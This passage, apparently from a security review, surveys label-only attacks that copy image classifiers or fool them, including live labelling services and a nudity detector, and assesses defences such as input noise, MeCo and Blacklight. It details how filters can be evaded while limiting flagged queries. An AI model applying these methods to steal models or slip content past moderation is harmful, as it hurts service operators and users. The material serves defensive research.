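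A substitute can agree with its target on most ordinary pictures without closely matching the target's decision boundary. Oliynyk and colleagues also used some of their substitutes to make adversarial examples with DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change to a picture that will alter the classifier's label. At most 16% of these examples fooled the target. The researchers suspect that larger changes would have fooled it more often.

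### Choosing which inputs to send

The same study trained 180 substitutes against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using only labels. The attacker's pictures came from CIFAR-10 itself, from CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same ten classes), or from Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from text. The table gives the agreement between the ResNet-34 target and a smaller substitute, ResNet-18:

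| Attacker's pictures | 1,000 queries | 10,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.5% | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Generated | 66.3% | 73.4% | 77.3% |

Training on 1,000 of the target's own training pictures produced a better copy than training on 45,000 generated ones. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose pictures that are harder to classify than the original data rather than easier ones. But the harder pictures they used were real photographs and the easier ones were generated, so realism could explain the difference just as well.

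Attackers can also misjudge how closely the substitute matches the target. On held-back generated pictures, the substitute agreed with the target 92.9% of the time, compared with 77.3% on real ones. With CINIC-10, the attacker's own test underestimated agreement, giving 77.9% compared with 89.6% on CIFAR-10.

An attacker with more pictures than queries can choose which pictures to send. In active learning, the attacker trains a rough substitute on a random sample and finds the remaining pictures closest to the substitute's decision boundary. The attacker then queries a varied subset of those and trains again. With 10,000 queries on generated pictures, this raised agreement from 73.4% to 78.6%. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, it raised agreement less and sometimes lowered it, probably because the rough substitute was too inaccurate to rank the pictures well.

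Choosing inputs well can reduce the number of queries much further when the attacker already has a useful way to represent the data. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) attacked networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the people in a network of co-authors. The researchers grouped the nodes into as many clusters as they had queries, requested the label of one node per cluster, and trained only the last stage of the substitute on those labels. On one dataset, 100 queries gave 91% accuracy, whereas an earlier method had needed about 5,000 queries and more detailed outputs. However, the attacker's data came from the same source as the target's, and the task was easy. Earlier researchers had reached 93.7% on this dataset by training only the last stage of an otherwise random network.

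### What else makes a copy succeed

Oliynyk and colleagues varied the pictures, the queries, the target, the substitute's architecture and the use of pre-training, in which a network first learns from another dataset.

Using the target's architecture for the substitute made little difference. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, a ResNet-34 substitute agreed with the ResNet-34 target on 93.5% of pictures, and a ResNet-18 substitute agreed on 93.4%. With 1,000 queries, the ResNet-18's agreement was almost four percentage points higher than the ResNet-34's.

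Pre-training probably mattered much more. Both ResNet substitutes started from ImageNet weights, while a third substitute, SimpleNet, was trained from scratch. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, SimpleNet agreed with the target on 51.0% of pictures and ResNet-18 agreed on 82.5%. With 45,000 queries, the gap shrank to two percentage points. SimpleNet also has a different architecture, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of pre-training.

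More accurate targets were easier to copy when the attacker had good data. A ResNet-18 trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures reached 91.7%, 93.4% and 95.4% agreement with targets that were 91.8%, 93.6% and 97.1% accurate, respectively. This is because substitutes reproduce correct labels more easily than mistakes, so they agree more often with a target that makes fewer mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the target's accuracy as a limit on agreement, but one of their substitutes slightly exceeded it, agreeing on 91.95% of pictures with a target that was 91.76% accurate. With generated pictures the order reversed, and agreement was 74.0% for the most accurate target and 78.8% for the least accurate.

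### What the missing scores cost

An attacker who sees scores of 0.70 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog" learns that this cat looks somewhat like a dog, information that is missing from the label "cat". According to Oliynyk and colleagues, every earlier study of image classifiers that compared scores with labels found that scores gave better substitutes. The advantage varied greatly. In one study with 100,000 queries, the substitute was 88.2% accurate with scores and 53.6% with labels. In another with 10,000 queries, agreement was 77.8% with scores and 75.4% with labels.

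The rule has at least one exception outside image classification. *Dagger* (2026) cites an early attack on graph networks in which training on labels gave higher agreement than training on scores.

An attacker can try to reconstruct scores by measuring distances to the decision boundary, but this takes a very large number of queries. In *ZOPGA-KD*, Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026) report that one such method from 2021 needed at least 4.4 billion queries on CIFAR-10 to produce a copy that was 59.5% accurate. Their own method, which uses raw scores, reached 78.4% with about 200 million queries.

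### Training a generator to find disagreements

An attacker with no suitable pictures can train a generator to make some. The pictures don't have to look like anything recognisable, as long as the target's labels for them help correct the substitute. Early data-free attacks trained the generator to produce pictures on which the substitute and the target gave different scores.

To improve such a generator, the attacker must work out how a small change to a picture would affect the disagreement. Because the target's weights are hidden, the attacker has to query slightly altered pictures and measure how the scores change. Such small alterations seldom change the label, so this method is poorly suited to a label-only attack.

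DisGUIDE, an attack from 2023, avoids the problem by training two substitutes. If they give a picture different labels, at least one of them must disagree with the target, so the target's answer will correct something. For each class, the generator's training measures the disagreement as

|p₁ − p₂| / 2

where p₁ and p₂ are the two substitutes' confidences in that class. If one gives "cat" 0.9 and the other 0.3, the disagreement is 0.3. The attacker has both substitutes' weights and can calculate how to increase this number without sending a query. A second term in the training objective keeps the pictures spread across the classes. The attacker queries the target only to label the finished pictures.

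The weakness of this design is that every update to the generator changes the kind of pictures it produces, which makes the substitutes' accuracy on real pictures swing up and down. An attacker without real pictures cannot tell which version to keep. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, ran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 and found that the substitute was 51.4% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million.

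### What MetaDFME changed

Nguyen and colleagues' attack, MetaDFME, trains the generator with the two nested loops of meta-learning. Each round has three steps:

1. Make a temporary copy of the generator and adjust it twice to increase the current substitutes' disagreement.
2. Use the temporary copy to generate pictures, query the target, and train the substitutes on the labels.
3. Move the original generator's parameters part of the way towards the temporary copy's.

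The last step is

θ ← θ + ε(θ̂ − θ)

where θ stands for the original parameters, θ̂ for the adjusted ones, and ε for the fraction of the distance to move. If a parameter is 1.0, its adjusted value is 1.4 and ε is 0.1, the new value is 1.04. The aim is for the original generator to keep the features that are useful round after round, so that the pictures change less. Like DisGUIDE, MetaDFME also stores old pictures and trains the substitutes on them again.

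The table compares the final accuracy of the substitutes. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and DFME is an early attack that needs scores.

| Dataset | Target | DFME (scores) | DisGUIDE (labels) | MetaDFME (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.1% | 55.8% (3 million queries) | 80.0% (1.2 million) | 90.3% (1.2 million) |
| SVHN | 96.5% | 86.3% (4 million) | 95.4% (2 million) | 95.7% (2 million) |
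| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 59.1% (30 million) | 81.8% (10 million) | 85.2% (10 million) |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 24.3% (30 million) | 50.2% (10 million) | 56.4% (10 million) |

On CIFAR-10, MetaDFME's clearest gain over DisGUIDE was in speed. During the second quarter of the attack, MetaDFME's substitute model averaged 76.4% accuracy and DisGUIDE's averaged 61.2%. In the last quarter, the averages were 83.0% and 80.9%.

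Two details weaken the comparison. First, MetaDFME reached 85.2% with two adjustments per round, but 83.2% with five and 81.0% with one, which is below DisGUIDE's score. Nguyen and colleagues compared these settings on real test pictures, which their attacker would not have. Second, DisGUIDE's developers had reported 87.9% on CIFAR-10, higher than MetaDFME's result, with only 8 million queries. However, according to Nguyen and colleagues, those developers had scaled the target's data to the same range as the generator's output. Nguyen and colleagues did not in their own tests, because a real attacker would rarely know the right range.

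### Starting from a public image generator

A generator that starts from random weights produces noise at first, which wastes queries. Stable Diffusion can produce recognizable pictures from the first query. Oliynyk and colleagues gave it short prompts such as "swan photo" and used active learning to choose among the images. After 10,000 queries, their substitute for the ResNet-34 target was 78.5% accurate.

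This attack relies on the photographs used to train Stable Diffusion, the substitute's ImageNet pre-training and the attacker's knowledge of the class names, although they call it data-free. Without active learning, a SimpleNet trained from scratch on 10,000 generated pictures matched the same target's labels on only 43.5% of test pictures, compared with 73.4% for the pre-trained ResNet-18.

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) also used Stable Diffusion and reported 52.1% agreement on SVHN after 2,000 queries. It describes the target as returning only labels, but its search looks for images on which the target's scores are most evenly spread, and a single label doesn't show how the scores are spread. The result is therefore weak evidence about label-only attacks.

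### Copying robustness as well

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so a model that resists adversarial examples is more valuable to steal. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a substitute can acquire some of this resistance from labels alone, without any real pictures. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the method generates pictures near the decision boundary and reuses them so that it needs fewer queries.

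On CIFAR-10, the substitute was 77.9% accurate on ordinary pictures, 4.7 points below the target. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, it was 39.5% accurate, 8.4 points below the target.

### What the queries would cost

Amazon Rekognition charges $0.001 per image to label the first million images, according to AWS's price list. The costs in the table assume that price for every query in the CIFAR-10 attacks. The attacks had different targets, so their accuracies are only roughly comparable.

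| Attack | Queries | Substitute's accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 photographs, chosen by active learning or a similar method | 10,000 | 85.9% | $10 |
| Stable Diffusion pictures, chosen by active learning | 10,000 | 78.5% | $10 |
| DisGUIDE, as first reported | 8 million | 87.9% | $8,000 |
| MetaDFME | 10 million | 85.2% | $10,000 |
| Boundary distances | at least 4.4 billion | 59.5% | at least $4.4 million |

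Large customers often pay less per image, but prices vary between services. At the rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, 10 million labels in one month would cost about $12,500. These sums leave out the cost of training the substitute. Still, if 10 million queries were enough to copy a classifier, a company that had spent millions on it could not rely on price alone to protect it.

### From small pictures to commercial models

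Ten million queries may not be enough for a larger model. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. 38 of the papers used CIFAR-10, only 8 used CIFAR-100, and none attacked a vision transformer. Methods that work on the simplest images can fail on slightly harder ones. For example, an attack that sent random noise worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

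The review also found that data-free attacks typically used at least 100 queries for every picture in the target's training set. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures, so the same ratio would mean 130 million queries, or $130,000 at Amazon's starting price. The true number could be much higher, because an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 picture and the classifier has 100 times as many classes. With 10 million queries on each dataset, MetaDFME's substitute reached 89% of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but 73% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. Nguyen and colleagues did not test MetaDFME on ImageNet.

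Public image generators may help with larger pictures. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes label-only tests on Tiny ImageNet and on small subsets of ImageNet. But this approach needs classes that the generator can produce, which is a problem for specialized medical or industrial images. Services may also limit queries. In a survey cited by the review, some practitioners reported limits below 1,000 or even 100 queries, while others reported no limit.

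A commercial classifier can be easier to copy if its developer adapted it from a public model, as many companies do, because the attacker can start from the same model or a similar one. Thesia and Suthar cite a 2025 study which found that classifiers adapted from vision transformers were easier to steal than convolutional networks, because the substitute could share their features. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the highest agreement, 96.8%, came from a pre-trained substitute copying a pre-trained target. An attacker with a similar starting model and plenty of relevant photographs is therefore a more plausible threat to a commercial classifier than one who has to generate every picture.

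## Tests on live services

Researchers have seldom tried label-only attacks on services they do not control, partly because they have to pay for every query. A test on 200 pictures with up to 5,000 queries each could take a million queries, which would cost $1,000 at Amazon's price. Most existing trials are small.

Brendel and colleagues ran an early test on a live service when they published the Boundary Attack in 2018. They fooled two models from the image recognition company Clarifai, one that identified brands and one that identified celebrities. According to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, early commercial trials like this one used only three to five pictures. So few pictures can show that an attack can work outside the laboratory, but they are far too few to estimate how often it would.

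### Four image-labelling services

Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack, which chooses its starting direction from the picture, on four commercial services: Imagga, Google Cloud Vision, Tencent's DetectLabel Pro and Baidu's general image recognition. They took random pictures from ImageNet and let each colour value change by up to 0.05 or 0.1, about 13 or 26 of the 255 steps in an image file. To save money, they compared DPAttack only with ADBA, the strongest competing attack in their earlier tests.

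| Service | Limit | DPAttack success | Average queries | ADBA success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 0.05 | 100% | 20 | 83% | 105 |
| Google | 0.05 | 100% | 19 | 53% | 28 |
| Tencent | 0.05 | 75% | 20 | 33% | 26 |
| Baidu | 0.05 | 90% | 20 | 65% | 26 |
| Imagga | 0.1 | 100% | 16 | 99% | 70 |
| Google | 0.1 | 100% | 16 | 68% | 26 |
| Tencent | 0.1 | 97% | 16 | 56% | 35 |
| Baidu | 0.1 | 99% | 16 | 80% | 27 |

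The averages cover successful attacks only. At a tenth of a cent per label, 20 queries cost two cents.

Liu and colleagues don't give the number of pictures or the query limit for these trials. Their usual test set has 200 pictures, which produces many half-percentages in their other results. The success rates here are all whole numbers, so they may have used 100 pictures or rounded the figures. With 100 pictures, the 75% on Tencent's service would have a margin of error of 8 or 9 points either way. DPAttack's lead over ADBA is larger than chance would explain everywhere except on Imagga at the looser limit.

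The services look easier to fool than a laboratory network. With the 0.05 limit, the same version of DPAttack succeeded on only 55% of pictures within 50 queries against ResNet-50. The labels may explain part of the difference. A labelling service can have many overlapping labels, so its top label for one photograph might be "dog", "puppy" or "mammal". If any change to the top label counts as a success, an attack can succeed without causing a serious error. The trials are therefore better evidence that the top label is unstable than that an attacker could hide a particular object.

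### What a live service adds

Fees and rate limits hinder some attacks much more than others. Twitter's published rules allowed 2,400 posts a day in 2023. At that rate, an attacker with one account could send DPAttack's 20 queries in minutes, but would need more than 11 years to send the 10 million queries that MetaDFME used to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier.

A live service may also alter each picture before classifying it. Suppose it averages neighbouring pixels to shrink a photograph from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224. Each new pixel then combines about 20 old ones, so a fine speckle of brighter and darker pixels largely cancels out. An attacker who doesn't know about the resizing can waste many queries on changes that never reach the classifier.

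Image files store colour values as whole numbers, which causes a similar problem because rounding can hide a small difference between two directions that an attack is comparing. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr had to make RayS's distance measurements about four times coarser to prepare it for a commercial service. The attack then found larger changes to the image than it would have with exact pixel values.

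Printing and scanning an adversarial example distorts it further. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) attacked eight classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They trained the classifiers themselves, so this was not a test on a live service, but they printed and scanned 20,000 adversarial examples to imitate how real ballots are processed. The classifiers' resistance to an attack differed between digital and printed ballots, and the difference was larger for black-box attacks than for attacks with full access to the classifier, so a digital test may be a poor guide to how an attack performs on printed ballots.

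The provider can also replace the model without telling its clients. If this happens during an attack, the decision boundary moves and the attacker's earlier measurements may no longer apply. DPAttack's perfect score on Google's service was measured on the model running at the time, and a later model might do better or worse.

### When a wrong query costs an account

Most benchmarks treat all queries as equally expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for systems that look for harmful material, such as a filter for nude images on a social network. Uploading a harmless photograph costs the user almost nothing. Uploading one that the filter flags may lead the company to suspend the account. They therefore measure the cost of an attack as

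total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c₁

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c₁ is the extra cost of a flagged one. A query is flagged if the classifier puts it in a forbidden class, whatever the picture really shows.

Attackers usually start with a picture that the filter would flag and try to alter it until the filter accepts it. Binary search is a poor choice because, on average, about half of its queries are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a drop. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Similarly, the attacker can start from an altered picture that the filter accepts and move towards the original in small steps, stopping at the first flagged query.

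With 1,000 possible positions for the boundary, the choices are:

| Search | Most queries needed | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | about 5 on average |
| Coarse steps, then fine steps | about 63 | at most 2 |
| Fine steps only | 1,000 | at most 1 |

This helps attacks that spend most of their queries measuring distances to the boundary. It does little for HopSkipJump's gradient estimate, which tests random points around the boundary. About half of those points fall on the flagged side, and the attacker can't avoid them without already knowing where the boundary is.

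Existing attacks rank in the same order by flagged queries as by total queries, but the order can change if the attacker redesigns the search. OPT, an attack from 2018, measures the distance to the boundary in many random directions. In its original form, it needed far more queries than HopSkipJump, but with fine steps it needed fewer flagged ones.

Whether the redesign pays depends on the price of a flagged query. Meta's rules imposed a one-day posting restriction after seven violations, while users could upload 1,000 photographs to a single album. From rules like these, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Their median query counts against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet give the following approximate costs, with one flagged query as the unit:

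| Attack | Flagged queries | All queries | Cost at 1,000 to 1 | Cost at 10,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 244 | 328 | 244 | 244 |
| RayS with fine steps | 103 | 390 | 103 | 103 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 | 955 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump with fine steps and OPT's gradient estimate | 611 | 1.1 million | 1,750 | 720 |
| OPT | 4,975 | 9,731 | 4,980 | 4,980 |
| OPT with fine steps | 686 | 1.7 million | 2,360 | 850 |

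The RayS figures are for a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel and the others for a Euclidean distance of 10, so they are not directly comparable. The redesign is worthwhile for RayS at either price, but for HopSkipJump only at the higher one. Even then, the attacker would need more than 15 months to send 1.1 million posts from one account at Twitter's limit. Debenedetti and colleagues similarly conclude that attacks limited by Euclidean distance may cost too much to use against a monitored system.

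They then tested both versions of RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had confidently labelled as unsafe. The detector returns a rating from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as flagged. To reach a median change of 32/255, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The version with fine steps needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. At seven violations per account, an attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. Nobody closed any accounts during the test, however, because the detector's clients are expected to send it such pictures.

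This detector was harder to fool than the laboratory models, and Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the limits of image files were the cause. A change of 32/255 is visible, although the pictures kept their original content. The task was also stricter than Liu and colleagues' because the attacker had to get the picture out of one particular category, and swapping one description for another was not enough. This older trial is probably the more relevant of the two for an operator of a content filter.

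An attacker can avoid flagged queries during the search by working on a copy of the classifier, but training the copy on the service's answers requires sending the service some forbidden material. Nobody has yet measured how many flagged queries this training would take in the trials described here.

### Do real attackers bother?

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022) that criminals mostly defeat machine learning systems by simple means, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial examples low priority. They wanted researchers to state the resources an attack takes and compare it with the attacker's other options. For example, someone trying to get a phishing page past an image classifier might just crop or blur the company's logo.

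A fraud case in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, supports this view. Two people in China got past a tax service's facial recognition check without needing to search for the classifier's decision boundary. They turned photographs into videos and fed these to the system in place of the phone's camera image.

The ballot attack faces the same objection. In Acharya and colleagues' scenario, the attacker can query the classifier and controls a printer that produces the ballots. The attacker adds faint marks to a blank bubble so that the machine reads it as a vote. Someone with that much access might find an easier way to interfere, although voters and officials may not notice the faint marks. The study concerns a future risk, because US elections have not yet fully adopted machine learning for reading ballots.

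The sceptics' case has weakened in one respect since 2022, because an attack that takes 20 queries and two cents is now little more trouble than blurring a logo, especially if someone else has already written the software. But this does not show that anyone is using such attacks. Researchers choose which services to test, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier trials targeted services that offer a query interface and do not appear to watch for forbidden content. Such trials show that an attack was feasible on a particular service at a particular time. Estimating how often attacks happen would require the operators' own records, and even these would miss attacks that nobody noticed.

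### Advice to operators

The official guidance is fairly general. For model stealing, NIST's 2025 taxonomy mentions limiting clients' queries and looking for suspicious ones, but warns that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around both. MITRE ATLAS recommends limiting queries, detecting unusual inputs, processing inputs to remove possible adversarial changes, and giving clients less detailed outputs. The last measure would not stop a label-only attack.

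Query limits are more useful, but a limit that makes copying a model impractical may still allow enough queries to find a single adversarial example. Even if a filter flagged all 20 queries of an attack as short as DPAttack's, an attacker allowed seven violations per account would need only three accounts. To stop such attacks, operators therefore have to link queries across accounts or recognize an attack from very few queries.

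## Defences with fixed rules

The defences in this section follow rules that the operator sets before deployment and that do not change in response to attackers. Some change a few answers regardless of who sent the query, so the operator does not need to keep a record of queries. Others use such a record to compare each query with earlier ones, and act only on those that look suspicious. Unlike adversarial training and differential privacy, most of these defences can protect a classifier that is already trained. Their developers tested them mainly on attackers who did not take the defence into account.

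### Random answers

Suppose a classifier has two labels, "cat" and "dog", and the service returns the wrong one with probability 0.2, independently for each query. An attacker who wants the true label can send the same picture nine times and take the most common answer. This fails only if at least five of the nine answers are false:

P(wrong) = Σ C(9, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9, which is about 0.02

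A benign user who queries once gets a false label 20% of the time. The attacker reduces that rate to 2% by making nine queries instead of one.

A halving search needs every step to be right, so it takes more repeats:

| Repeats per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that a 20-step search succeeds | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| 9 | 2% | 67% | 180 |
| 21 | 0.1% | 98% | 420 |

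At Amazon's price, 420 queries cost 42 cents.

The service can make repeated queries useless to an attacker by always giving the same answer to the same picture. It can do this without storing the picture, by using a secret key and a hash of the picture to decide whether to give a false answer. A hash is a short string that looks random but is always the same for the same input.

But the attacker can send near-copies. Changing one colour value by one step out of 255 produces a completely different hash, and so a new random decision, but almost never changes the true label. A photograph has thousands of colour values, so the attacker will not run out of copies.

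An attacker who wants to copy the model doesn't need to repeat queries. If the service labels about 80 of 100 similar cat pictures "cat", a network trained on those answers will usually learn "cat". Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) proved a version of this for classifiers with two labels and a flat boundary. Without a defence, the copy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries. Random flips don't change that rate as long as the service flips fewer than half of the labels. They can increase the number of queries the attacker needs, but they don't stop the error from shrinking towards zero.

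### Changing one label in a hundred

Few services could tolerate 20% false labels. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences limited to changing about 1% of labels. One adds noise to each picture before classifying it. The other, region-based classification, classifies many copies of the picture with small random changes and returns the most common label.

Neither defence worked. In most cases, the performance of the attacker's copy fell by no more than 1%. This is unsurprising because an attacker who sends 10,000 queries gets only about 100 altered labels, and that few errors usually do little harm to training.

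Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that no current proactive defence can protect an image classifier that returns only labels. A proactive defence tries to spoil the attacker's copy of the model, whereas a watermark only helps to prove the theft later. Their conclusion goes further than their evidence, which covers two methods at one setting. Their attackers also had relevant photographs or realistic generated pictures, and some defences work better against attackers who have neither.

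### Noise on the input

Adding noise to the input makes more sense than randomly flipping labels against attackers who search for the decision boundary. Random flips affect all pictures equally, but input noise mostly changes the labels of pictures near the boundary, where boundary attacks send most of their queries and benign users send few.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed this approach and found that its strength depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's. Suppose an attacker at a flat boundary takes a step of length s away from it and asks for the label. If the defender's noise has a standard deviation of σ in that direction, the answer is wrong with probability

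Φ(−s/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker can still take a majority vote, but the number of repeats grows quickly:

| Defender's noise | Wrong answers | Repeats needed for about 2% error |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the attacker's step | almost none | 1 |
| Equal to the step | 16% | 7 |
| Ten times the step | 46% | about 660 |

The attacker can also take longer steps, but this gives a rougher estimate of the boundary. A benign user's image that lies three standard deviations of the noise from the boundary gets a wrong label only about once in 740 queries. Input noise therefore suits a service much better than random flips if its clients mostly send images far from the boundary.

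### Errors that averaging cannot remove

A majority vote works only if the true label is still the most common answer. Suppose a defence changes the label of one picture from "cat" to "dog" 70% of the time. The majority of nine repeats will then be "dog" with 90% probability, and further repeats will only make the attacker surer of the wrong answer. A defence can produce such errors by making its changes depend on the query.

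MeCo, which Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, does this with noise tailored to each picture. A small network takes a picture x and some random numbers and produces noise h(x). The service then classifies x + h(x) instead of x. The developers train the noise network and the classifier together to minimize

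classification error on x + h(x) + γ · (change in the scores caused by h(x))

where γ sets how strongly to penalize changes in the scores. They do this on the classifier's own training pictures, some of which they first alter to make them harder. The noise network therefore learns to leave such pictures' labels alone. Nothing in the training protects the labels of strange pictures, such as those that an attacker's generator produces.

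Wang, Shen and colleagues tested MeCo against DFMS-HL, a label-only attack that trains a copy on generated pictures. It used 8 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 10 million for CIFAR-100. The figures for the copy are for a ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Copy's accuracy, no defence | With MeCo | Clean accuracy, no defence | With MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 76.9% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.6% | 59.3% | 76.7% | 75.4% |

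Three older defences that alter the scores had almost no effect on this attack. MeCo did better, but the attacker still got a usable copy.

A later comparison was less favourable. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a DFMS attack on different networks and found that MeCo lowered the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 2.9 percentage points, from 68.7% to 65.9%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the copies were slightly more accurate with MeCo than without it. Wang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that MeCo adds less noise, and so protects less well, when the attacker's pictures resemble the training data, as a good collection of photographs would.

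A defender can also create lasting errors in the attacker's copy by moving the whole decision boundary. Suppose a filter labels a comment "toxic" if its toxicity score is above 0.5, and the defender raises the cut-off to 0.55. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 5% of the labels benign users get are false. The attacker's copy learns 0.55, and even after a million queries it disagrees with the original filter on 5% of comments. If the defender had flipped 5% of labels at random instead, the copy would have learned 0.5.

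Wang, Yang and Ding proved that under a constant shift of this kind, the copy's worst-case error is proportional to the share of labels that the defender changes. The attacker's copy is about as good as the service that benign users receive, so the shift protects the model only by making that service worse.

Their practical method, Misleading Shift, shifts scores towards the class that the classifier predicts most often for the queries. It adds a constant δ to the logarithm of that class's score, then rescales the scores to add up to one. Suppose the classifier labels most of the queried comments "normal" and δ is 1. A comment with scores of 0.3 for "normal" and 0.7 for "toxic" then gets 0.54 and 0.46, so its label changes from "toxic" to "normal". Only comments with an original toxicity score above 0.73 are still labelled "toxic".

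Wang, Yang and Ding tested the method on a hate speech detector trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Without a defence, an attacker could build a copy with 85% accuracy from 1,000 queries. With Misleading Shift, the copy put nearly everything in the same class. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments found with the share of "toxic" labels that are right, fell close to zero. Shuffling the scores at random did little to stop the attack.

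The detector in this test returned scores, so the result is only indirect evidence about label-only attacks. The researchers expect a similar effect with labels because of their theorem. But with labels, the defence can mislead the attacker only by giving false answers. In the example, the filter would mislabel every comment scoring between 0.5 and 0.73, and each mistake would let a toxic comment through. A client who wants to keep abuse off a website would probably find that worse than the same number of random errors.

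### Remembering earlier queries

If a service can recognize suspicious queries, it can give everyone else truthful answers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed this approach in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker searching for an adversarial example sends many pictures that are almost the same, which ordinary clients seldom do. Their detector, designed for services that return only labels, looks for this pattern in three steps:

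1. A neural network compresses each query into a short numerical code. The developers train it to give similar codes to a picture and a slightly rotated or shifted version of it.
2. The detector measures the average distance from the new code to the nearest codes among the same account's recent queries.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its record.

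Storing codes takes less space than storing pictures and carries less risk to clients' privacy. Comparing raw pixels would also be easier to evade, because a small rotation changes many pixel values. The service can wait for a random number of further queries before it cancels the account, so the attacker can't tell which query triggered the alarm.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if they were all sent as queries. A client loses their account after a single false alarm, so if this rate applied independently to each query, an honest client who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of losing theirs. The researchers note that a real service may need a lower rate.

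An attacker can always open another account, so the defence was judged by how many accounts an attack would need. Clearing the record of queries after each detection helps the attacker, because the next few queries have no earlier ones to match. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that this defence caught fewer than 2% of an attack's queries, and that attackers who carried on after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

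### Blacklight

Blacklight compares each query with earlier ones from every client, so spreading an attack over many accounts doesn't hide it. Comparing whole pictures would take too long. Instead, Blacklight reduces each picture to a fingerprint:

1. It quantizes the picture, which means rounding the colour values to coarse steps, such as 50 out of 255.
2. It slides a window along the rounded values and hashes the contents of each window. Identical windows produce identical hashes, but nobody can work back from a hash to the picture.
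3. It keeps a small selection of the hashes as the fingerprint and looks for the earlier query that shares the most hashes with it.
4. If the number of shared hashes is above a threshold, it flags the new query as part of an attack.

For example, take two versions of a strip of eight colour values:

| Query | Colour values | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 112, 118, 64, 70, 201, 207, 98, 38 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 4, 4, 1, 0 |
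| New | 115, 114, 61, 73, 205, 203, 101, 35 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 4, 4, 2, 0 |

Every colour value has changed, but only one rounded value has. A window of four values fits in five positions along the strip. The first three windows are the same in both versions, so three of the five hashes match.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight on five attacks, including HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. It flagged most of the attacks within two to six queries. The Boundary Attack took longer to flag, but fewer than 40 queries on average. In the other four attacks, Blacklight flagged more than 90% of the queries. When the service refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker persisted. The version published in 2022 extends the method to text classification.

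To save storage, the operator clears the record of past queries every day or two. An attacker could exploit this by sending only one related query between resets. With daily resets, an attack that needs 1,000 queries would take almost three years. DPAttack, which averaged 20 queries or fewer on commercial services, would take about three weeks.

### Telling an attack from a camera

Blacklight relies on the assumption that benign users rarely send pictures that are nearly the same, but a security camera does so all day. In June 2026, Lee, Fang and Chang, in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested how often this causes false alarms. They gave three detectors 100 sequences of each of four kinds, with 50 pictures in each sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged, with CIFAR-10 first and ImageNet second:

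| Sequence | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
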